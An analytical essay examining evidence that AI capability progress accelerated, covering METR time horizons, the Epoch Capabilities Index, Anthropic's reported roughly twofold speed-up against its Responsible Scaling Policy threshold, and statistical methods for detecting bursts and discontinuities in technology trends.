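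The evidence for a faster pace built up slowly. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues' paper, then titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported an exploratory check that left out the shortest tasks and found growth from 2023 to 2025 within 11% of the rate since 2019. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the paper's main authors, reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since that paper, compared with 2.6-fold at the old pace. The author also warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

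Growth rates are hard to estimate over shorter periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that METR's confidence intervals for the time horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. On the old suite, the central estimates imply that the time horizon doubled every 258 days between the two models. The ends of the intervals allow anything from no growth to a doubling every 122 days, although this range exaggerates the uncertainty because both models attempted the same tasks.

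*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the individual task results with four curves for ability over time: a straight line, two that speed up and one that levels off. All four fitted the data from the new task suite about equally well. Adding the older models produced a visible kink that a single smooth trend fitted poorly. This supports a change of pace around 2024, but the data after the kink don't show whether the new pace was constant.

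Other ways of estimating the horizons would probably shrink the speed-up without removing it. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives to METR's success curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon doubles about 8.2 times in two years. Lowering the final horizon by 35% reduces this to 7.6 doublings, or one every 96 days.

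### Possible causes

Some explanations for the speed-up don't fit its timing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, came too early, since OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT, released in January 2022.

The first public models to use longer reasoning at answer time were o1-preview and o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024. Longer reasoning could explain the jump, but some models on the faster trend, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out earlier. In the updated ECI data, the non-reasoning frontier rose by 1.3 points a year from March 2023 to April 2024, then by 11.3 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The single line of 6.4 points a year does not show this change.

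Perhaps the other developers were catching up with GPT-4, and the frontier could move again once they had. A pace of 11.3 points a year isn't far above the 8.3 measured over the longest baseline, given how uncertain the scores are. Without the reasoning models, the case for a speed-up in 2024 would be weak.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show more directly what reasoning added. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, on the base model of V3 and released it less than a month after V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more total training compute than V3, yet it scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI, which is about a year of progress at the non-reasoning pace. On METR's old suite, the gain was smaller. The time horizon rose from 18 minutes to 27, or about three and a half months of progress at the long-run rate. The effects of the extra training and the longer answers can't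 be separated in this comparison, because R1 had both.

More training compute is a poor explanation for the speed-up. Epoch AI's estimates are 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Compute rose only about threefold in the two and a half years when the ECI frontier gained 24 points. The estimates are rough, and they exclude the compute companies use for experiments and for answering questions. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues similarly from the longer record that compute and time horizons had both grown by a factor of three to four a year, and that horizons then began to grow faster without faster growth in compute.

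The same post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Companies at first used little of their compute for it, so they could multiply that amount quickly without a large increase in the total. This would explain a lasting change in slope, which a one-time switch to longer reasoning would not. Outsiders can't easily test this explanation, because developers publish little about how much reinforcement learning they use or when they began using it on ordinary models.

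Training aimed at tasks that a computer can check fits the speed-up in mathematics and programming. But progress on WeirdML apparently did not speed up, even though a computer can check those answers too, so the explanation may have to be narrower. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which allow no outside tools and few attempts. If so, the gains came largely from practice at working with tools and correcting mistakes over many steps.

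Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together best match the timing of the speed-up. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time and models that generate chains of reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Seventeen records are too few to show how much each contributed. A flaw in the index's scale could also account for part of the change, but it could hardly explain the gap between V3 and R1, which are close in date and were scored on many of the same tests.

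### Whether the faster pace has lasted

On the ECI, the faster pace continued through the latest record in the September update, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June 2026 with 162.5 points. The reasoning line stood at 162.0 that day. The frontier rose at a nearly constant pace, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, although one developer's internal data suggest a later acceleration at that company.

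These results make a one-time jump a very unlikely explanation. If the non-reasoning line had continued, it would have reached about 144 points by June 2026. By then, the gap between the two lines had grown from 4.7 points to about 18, which is nearly three years of progress at the non-reasoning pace. Even at 8.3 points a year from April 2024, the frontier would have reached only about 146 by that date.

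No model in the data beat Claude Fable 5 between June and mid-August, while the trend line rose to 164.5. Claude Fable 5's score was still within the 90% prediction interval, which had a lower bound of 161.2. Two months without a new record is not unusual, since o1 held the lead for more than three months in the middle of the fast period.

METR's time horizons aren't enough to tell whether the pace has held. The most recent addition in METR's list of updates dates from 8 May 2026, so the newest models are missing, and the suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also cites a review in which at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Metavert gives a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days in METR's corrected results (95% interval 104 to 158), and the figure for the whole record is about 188 days,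 according to Poleg. Both are close to the January values, so the correction didn't remove the speed-up.

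## The speed-up reported at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

The frontier on the public ECI rose at a nearly constant pace from late 2024 to June 2026, but Anthropic's models seem to have started improving about twice as fast in late 2025. The first evidence came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. By November there was about a year of data, including scores for unreleased models, and METR had examined the data from inside the company.

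### One model, many slope ratios

In the Mythos system card, Anthropic compared how fast its AECI scores rose before and after a breakpoint. The ratio of the two slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint chosen. The low end would be about as large as the speed-up Epoch AI found for 2024, while the high end would mean Anthropic was making a year of its earlier progress in under three months.

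One model can produce nearly all of that range. On a trend rising by 13.6 AECI points a year, Mythos stood 5.8 points above the line, which is about five months of earlier progress. If the index followed the old line up to the breakpoint and then rose straight to Mythos, T years later, the slope ratio is:

1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

| Breakpoint before Mythos | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 |
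| 4 months | 2.3 |
| 3 months | 2.7 |
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 6 to 7 weeks | about 4.3 |

This is only an approximation, since Anthropic's own fits also depend on the other models near the break. But it shows that 4.3 is no stronger evidence of a burst than 1.86, because both figures describe the same 5.8 points.

Measuring the jump in months of earlier progress avoids the problem with the breakpoint, but estimates still differed. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the old trend line, Anthropic made about seven months of progress in the two months before Mythos. Todd had estimated six. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon, from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos. At one doubling every 89 days, that would normally take more than eight months. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they could not be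 used to check the 87-hour figure. The conversion also assumes that index points still correspond to doublings as they did for weaker models.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so that Anthropic makes two years of progress in one. A year of fast progress with other causes doesn't count, and neither does one strong model.

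Most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 lies above 2, so the slope ratios alone could not show that Anthropic was below its threshold. The company's case depended on what caused the gains, which it acknowledged were above its earlier trend but credited to human research rather than help from AI. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

The timing somewhat supports Anthropic's explanation. Its staff got general access to an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out. Mythos can therefore have done little to speed up its own development, though earlier Claude models could have helped. Any effect of Mythos on research would appear mainly in later models.

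### What each reading predicted

If Mythos was a one-time jump, Anthropic's best models would afterwards stay about 5.8 points above the old trend line, whereas a faster pace of progress would keep widening the gap. A line 1.9 times as steep as the old one, starting in mid-October 2025, passes almost exactly through Mythos, so in April both explanations fitted equally well.

| Months after Mythos | Points above the old line after a level jump | Points above the old line at 1.9 times the old pace |
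|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 18.0 |

Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon after Mythos, scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, putting it less than a month ahead of schedule. A lasting jump in the company's methods, or a faster pace that applied to every new model, should have lifted Opus 4.7 by nearly 6 points as well. Its score was therefore evidence against any general speed-up at Anthropic by that date, whether sudden or gradual.

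Opus 4.7 was weak evidence about the frontier. Mythos belonged to a new family of larger models, and training a larger model than before may give a company a one-time advantage that its smaller models don't share. Opus 4.7 could also fall short of Mythos without lowering Anthropic's record. Outsiders needed later models of the largest size to separate the two readings, but by the summer some of these were available only inside Anthropic.

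### Estimates before METR's assessment

METR had already criticised the way Anthropic judged its own acceleration. In February 2026, before Mythos, Anthropic published a Risk Report that covered the dangers of automated research. In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all of the research alone.

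The February case was hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, had a public and a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic described a large boost to its research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

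METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" misled readers about how near the threshold was, although it was close to Anthropic's central estimate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration.

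According to thezvi, two later system cards also estimated the speed-up, with the Opus 5.5 card putting it at 1.5 or more and the Haiku 5.5 card at about 1.7.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | 1.86 to 4.3 | Slope ratio of AECI scores |
| August | Public Risk Report | Below 2 | Speed-up of research from AI |
| August | Private Risk Report | Just below 2 | Speed-up of research from AI |
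| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Speed-up, as thezvi reports it |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Speed-up, as thezvi reports it |
| November | METR | 1.9 | Slope ratio of AECI scores |

Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The estimate rose because the data were more complete, and the pace may not have changed between the two estimates, so the last three rows are not evidence of a rising trend.

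### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and that METR was not paid, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

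They held about 15 interviews and had access to far more than benchmark scores. According to a list quoted by thezvi, the data included training compute, staff numbers, lines of code, spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The scores of unreleased models were especially important for measuring the pace. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. With their scores included, METR estimated a slope ratio of 1.9 since October 2025.

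METR's results came with three ranges, which are easy to confuse:

| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval for METR's main analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates from other reasonable ways of analysing the scores |
| About 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR, given everything it saw |

The confidence interval reflects noise in the scores and assumes the main analysis is correct. It comfortably excludes a constant pace, but one of the alternative analyses found almost no speed-up. The last range is METR's judgement of the company's real pace on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It draws on the interviews and other internal data as well as the index.

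Most of the METR staff on the project accepted a figure of about 2, but some disagreement remained. METR had thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute. This prior view makes it less likely that the figure is the result of confirmation bias.

### Mythos and the slope after it

METR's data are strong evidence against a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but they are compatible with a jump and a smaller change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the data quite well.

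This is an informal fit without a confidence interval, but the result makes sense because when two lines have to meet, a jump in the middle makes the later line steeper, as happened with the ECI in 2024. The ratio of 1.9 may therefore summarize Anthropic's gains over the whole year well but overstate how fast its models were improving by the end of it. But METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

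The dates of the unreleased models could also affect the slope. If an analyst dated older models by their release and new ones by the end of their training, the new scores would appear too early. Dating the latest models two months early would make a constant pace look about 1.2 times as fast over the last year. This effect is much too small to explain a ratio of 1.9, but it would matter if the true ratio were 1.3. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates in the chart as public models, which suggests that this error is small or absent.

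The choice of companies made a bigger difference, as the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its ratio of 1.9 exaggerates the company's acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would distort the combined estimate and could make Anthropic's own ratio more accurate.

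### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

Training compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, so it could explain a speed-up only if it had started growing faster. METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against a surge in compute as the explanation for the whole year, although part of Mythos's jump may still have come from its size.

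Something else must then have made research more productive. METR estimated that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. Its interviews and Anthropic's surveys were consistent with AI use doubling the pace, mostly by assisting researchers rather than by carrying out projects on its own.

The 80% is a judgement, not a calculation that outsiders can repeat. Even with faster growth in training compute ruled out, the speed-up could have other causes, such as new ideas from researchers or more compute for experiments. METR described its attribution as substantially uncertain and thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

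That last point is hard to reconcile with a constant new pace. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra progress is 0.9 times the old pace throughout the year. If AI supplied half of that extra progress in late 2025 and 80% of it a year later, the contribution of everything else would have fallen from 0.45 to 0.18 times the old pace while AI's contribution rose by the same amount.

This could have happened if a new training method brought large gains at first and smaller ones later, while AI help kept increasing. Or the pace may have risen during the year, and the single straight line averages a slower start with a faster finish. Under the first explanation, Anthropic's progress would depend more on AI than it did a year before, but would be no faster than when the speed-up began.

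### Did Anthropic repeat OpenAI's speed-up?

After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist argued instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, that the ECI speed-up of 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI, which set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. This doubling is visible on the ordinary ECI, without Anthropic's internal scores.

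On this view, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, and the frontier of the whole field never moved four times as fast as before. If reinforcement learning for reasoning caused OpenAI's speed-up, it could also have caused Anthropic's a year later. AI agents could hardly have caused OpenAI's, because they were not yet good enough to help much with research.

The argument fits both the nearly constant pace of the public frontier since late 2024 and the lower ratio of 1.4 when METR included all developers. METR's view of late 2025 is also compatible with it. But two similar slope ratios don't establish a common cause, and Anthropic already had reasoning models well before its pace changed. For the argument to hold, large-scale reinforcement learning would have to have arrived later than the first reasoning models.

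METR's finding about training compute does not establish the cause either, because spending on reinforcement learning can multiply, as it may have done in 2024, without total training compute growing faster. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning, so it may have had good reasons, which are not public, for preferring AI assistance as the explanation.

### Reports of twelvefold productivity

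In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

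Suppose half the duration of a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI speeds up only the other half. If AI makes that half 6 times as fast, the whole project is finished 1.7 times as fast. At 12 times, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of the original time, so it is finished 1.8 times as fast. Doubling everyone's productivity from 6 to 12 times would therefore barely change the pace of the project.

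The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate even if every answer was accurate, but they are also compatible with many other values, depending on how much of the work AI can speed up. People may also misjudge their own gains. METR noted in its May review that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

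Anthropic's threshold requires AI to cause a doubling of the pace, so a total pace of about twice the old one would not be enough if other factors contributed. If the slope ratio is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would raise the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old one. With the same 80% share, the slope ratio would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. All three of METR's ranges include 2.25, so the estimates can't establish whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

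Ajeya Cotra of METR took a firmer view. In a comment quoted by thezvi, she wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy. METR separately reviewed the August Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

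The disagreement is partly about how to use a threshold when the measurement is this imprecise. If Anthropic waits until the data clearly show a factor above 2, it will probably act long after the real factor has passed 2. If it acts as soon as 2 is plausible, it will sometimes act too early. For an early warning, acting too early seems much less serious than acting too late.

### Easy-to-check tasks and a slow baseline

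The AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so Anthropic's models may have sped up less on ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published figures of comparable quality, so it is unclear whether his criticism applies to Anthropic. METR, however, saw evidence that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

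METR's concern that its baseline was unusually slow is more directly relevant to the slope ratio. According to dprkay, the later trend on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 therefore implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. If 20 points a year were a fairer estimate of that earlier pace, the ratio would be about 1.45.

The baseline period also covers the months when OpenAI had already sped up and Anthropic, on nostalgebraist's reading, had not. A company that falls behind can catch up by adopting methods that others have already tried, so Anthropic could have improved at twice its old pace for a while without AI research in general speeding up. Catching up would explain a temporary burst better than a lasting one, so it would be a weaker explanation if Anthropic kept the faster pace after taking the lead.

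### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can still refit the trend and argue about the slope ratio, as dprkay did, because METR's chart includes AECI scores for the unreleased models. But they have much less evidence about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

METR warned that even with full access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Publishing everything would have let other researchers check how METR weighed conflicting evidence, though it would not have settled the cause.

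Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

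McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Even a rough figure for how quickly Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning grew in 2025 would help test nostalgebraist's explanation, but McCandlish wants to keep that kind of detail from competitors.

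## Checking whether many tasks speed up at once

The evidence for the speed-ups in 2024 and at Anthropic came largely from indexes that give each model a single score. A single score can obscure how broad the progress is, so an analyst also has to count the individual tasks on which progress sped up in the same period.

### Counting breakthroughs

The simplest method is to count breakthroughs per year and test whether they cluster more than chance would explain. The analyst has to fix the list of tasks and the definition of a breakthrough before looking at the results, because otherwise it is easy to find more breakthroughs in the years that already seem exciting. For example, a breakthrough could be any record that beats the task's own trend by at least as much as the task used to improve in a year.

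Suppose the counts for six years are 2, 3, 2, 9, 8 and 3. If breakthroughs happened independently and at a constant rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The dispersion test checks whether the variance is too large:

1. The 27 breakthroughs have a mean of 4.5 a year.
2. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 49.5. Dividing by 5 (one less than the number of years) gives a variance of 9.9.
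3. The dispersion is 9.9 / 4.5, or 2.2. A constant rate would give about 1.
4. Multiplying the dispersion by 5 gives a chi-square of 11.0, on 5 degrees of freedom.

At a constant rate, chi-square would exceed 11.07 only 5% of the time, so this result falls just short of significance. The test ignores the order of the years, so it would give the same result if the 9 and the 8 were far apart instead of clumped in the fourth and fifth years. It also has little power. If the rate doubled for two of the six years, with the same total, the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

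A test designed to detect clumps works better here. If 27 breakthroughs were scattered at random over six years, a given pair of neighbouring years would have a 0.15% chance of containing 17 or more. There are five such pairs, so the chance that at least one would contain that many is at most 0.8%. If the analyst also tried windows of one and three years, this upper limit would rise to about 2.3%.

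Both tests assume that breakthroughs are independent, which is rarely true in AI because a strong model often sets records on several tasks at once. If every record-setting model produced exactly two breakthroughs, the variance would be twice the mean, and a dispersion of 2.2 would be unremarkable. The counts also rise when researchers track more tasks, so nine breakthroughs on 90 tasks is the same rate as two on 20.

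### Kleinberg's burst algorithm

Yearly counts depend on where one year ends and the next begins. In *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, Kleinberg (2002) instead used the gaps between events. He developed the method to organise his large email archive, but it works for any list of dated events.

In its simplest form, the algorithm assumes that events arrive either at a normal rate or at a faster burst rate. It divides the record into normal and burst periods so that the total cost is as low as possible. Each gap has a cost, which is lower the better the gap suits the rate assumed at that point:

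cost of a gap = rate × length of gap − ln(rate)

Suppose the normal rate is one breakthrough every four months and the burst rate is one a month. A gap of half a month has a negative log-likelihood of 1.51 at the normal rate and 0.50 at the burst rate, so treating it as part of a burst lowers the total by 1.01.

The algorithm also adds a penalty for switching to the faster rate, so that a brief run of short gaps that happens by chance doesn't count as a burst. In Kleinberg's main version, the usual penalty for moving up one level is the natural logarithm of the number of gaps, and there is no penalty for returning to the normal rate. With 26 gaps the penalty is 3.3, so a burst needs at least four half-month gaps in a row.

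The penalty for starting a burst also keeps brief gaps from splitting a long burst in two. If a four-month gap occurs in the middle of a burst, staying at the burst rate adds 1.6 to the total penalty, which is less than the 3.3 added by starting a second burst. The full algorithm has a series of increasingly fast rates, so a long burst can contain shorter, more intense ones.

Kleinberg set the normal rate to the average over the whole record. Tatti (2019), in *Discovering bursts revisited*, showed that this can hide bursts, because a long burst raises the average. In one of his artificial series, 300 of the 500 gaps belonged to a burst at twice the normal rate, which made the overall average about 1.4 times the normal rate. The algorithm located the burst much more accurately when it used the true normal rate. In the six-year example, the overall average is 4.5 breakthroughs a year, but the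 four quiet years average 2.5. Calculating the normal rate from a period before the suspected burst avoids this problem. Tatti instead estimates the normal rate together with the bursts.

Records set on the same day are a bigger problem for AI data. If one model sets four records at once, the three gaps between them are practically zero, and each favors a burst by about 1.4. The total of 4.2 exceeds the penalty of 3.3 for starting a burst, so a single release would count as one. The analyst can avoid this by entering each model only once, but then the result no longer shows how many tasks improved.

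*Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) also applied the algorithm to the history of AI, looking for bursts of particular words in publications and funding records from 1998 to 2017. The bursts show when a topic was attracting papers and money, which could be years before or after the systems became more capable.

### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

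Counting breakthroughs gives one that barely meets the definition the same weight as an enormous one. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured the size of each jump as the number of years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress. The group wanted to find out how common abrupt progress had been in other technologies, as a baseline for what to expect from AI.

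*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarised the results for 38 trends, including building heights, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the temperatures at which materials become superconductors. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many years ahead of it the record was. They counted anything over 10 years as a discontinuity and anything over 100 years as a large one. Grace called a discontinuity robust if she also judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

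Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities, and five caused robust discontinuities equal to 10 to 100 years of progress. Another 48 events passed the 10-year threshold, but the earlier trends were too unclear for the jumps to be remarkable.

About 32% of the trends AI Impacts examined had at least one large robust discontinuity. This is an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts selected trends for being discontinuous, partly from suggestions it had paid for. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate investigation on the forum LessWrong, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It also considers the possibility that only a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of the technologies.

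Some of the jumps depend on which curve the researchers fitted. The nineteenth-century steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it was about 400 years ahead of the trend in the size of British warships. But the growth in warship size was closer to a hyperbola than to a line or an exponential. Against a hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early, and all the jumps in the warship trends themselves disappear, eight on one measure of size and eleven on the other.

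Similarly, if progress speeds up smoothly on many AI benchmarks, a straight baseline would make the latest records look like a cluster of breakthroughs. But a different curve can't remove every jump. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives improved from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, which no reasonable curve through the earlier data would have predicted.

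The size of a jump in years also depends heavily on how slow earlier progress was. AI Impacts (2015) put the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, 351 years ahead of the trend in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean, and the Lockheed Constellation of 1945 only 25 years ahead. The 1919 aircraft was about 80 knots faster than the best liners, while the Constellation was 114 knots faster than the record-breaking aircraft of 1938. The later gain was larger in knots but equalled far fewer years of progress, because aircraft had made speeds rise faster in the meantime.

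Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Once they could, all of that progress appeared at once in the transatlantic speed record. Scores can jump similarly on AI benchmarks that give no partial credit. If many tasks need the same skill, such as using software tools without getting stuck, scores on all of them could jump together after gradual progress in that skill.

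Thresholds of 10 and 100 years are far too high for AI, where few benchmarks have ten years of data. AlexNet, the image-recognition system, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and computer chess improved so smoothly that Grace found a four-year lead in 2008 striking. The jump from reasoning models in 2024 equaled about nine months of earlier progress, and Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. A threshold of six months or a year would be more useful, provided the baseline is long enough to measure leads that small.

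Grace also noticed that the growth rate changed relatively sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. The method may produce part of the overlap, because when growth speeds up, new records soon get far ahead of the old trend even without a separate jump.

### Thousands of older benchmarks

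The largest search for bursts across AI tasks covers the years before today's language models. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results from 2008 to mid-2021 for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing (*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, 2022). Most benchmarks had too few results to show a trend, so the researchers kept only series with at least five records over at least a year. This left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks.

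A clustering program sorted these series by shape: 460 grew steadily, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply. Bursts on single benchmarks were therefore fairly common, but this sorting doesn't show whether they happened at the same time.

To compare timing, Ott and colleagues expressed each new record as a share of the benchmark's total improvement:

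relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

Large relative improvements in language processing clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. The researchers suggest that language capabilities may have received a boost while benchmark scores still had room to rise. In computer vision, they found a wide variety of patterns. The evidence suggests a modest burst in language processing but no matching burst in computer vision.

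The measure can't show how large the gains were, because it scales each benchmark's improvements to add up to 1. Records of 60%, 70% and 90% produce the same two values as records of 90.0%, 90.1% and 90.3%. Many new language benchmarks also appeared in 2018 and 2019. If the first improvements on a new benchmark tend to be the easiest, large relative gains would cluster in those years even if the pace of research hadn't changed.

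Missing results are another problem, because two ordinary steps can look like one large jump when the record between them is missing. Ott and colleagues estimated that their data contained about a third of all published records. That estimate is based on only 14 record-setting papers in a sample of 365, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to just over half.

### Evidence from separate domains since 2025

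In 2025, METR compared time horizons in several domains and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so a domain can be far behind others while improving at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an example of a short horizon. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%, compared with about 73% for people. Those scores are now out of date.

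The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured time horizons in cybersecurity, on tasks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of their doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The later estimate is for models since late 2024, at a success rate of 80%.

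The ratio of the two doubling times is 1.7, but this compares two successive estimates, not an earlier period with a later one. A few strong new models could account for much of the difference. Leaving out any single model from the February data kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so that estimate, at least, didn't depend on one result.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Two such results from different companies are stronger evidence of acceleration than a single outlier. But AISI considered it unclear whether they marked a lasting change of pace, and its tasks were too easy to tell. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

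To keep results comparable, AISI allowed the models only 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. Recent models benefit most from a larger allowance, so the limit probably hides some of their progress. A newer version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, where it could use up to 100 million tokens. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other. However, Mythos scored almost exactly as predicted on the widely cited cybersecurity test that Newport and Point Estimate discussed, so even within one domain, whether progress appears to have sped up can depend on the benchmark.

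The pace can differ considerably in other domains. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) measured horizons on mathematical problems. *Think Fast* (2026) covered a broader mix of tasks but required models to answer without first writing out their reasoning.

| Tasks | Source | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Euler mathematics | *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* | 50% | About 75 days |
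| Software, without Mythos | AISI's calculation from METR's data | 80% | 4.2 months |
| Cybersecurity, before Mythos | AISI | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Mixed tasks without written reasoning | *Think Fast* | 50% | 373 days |

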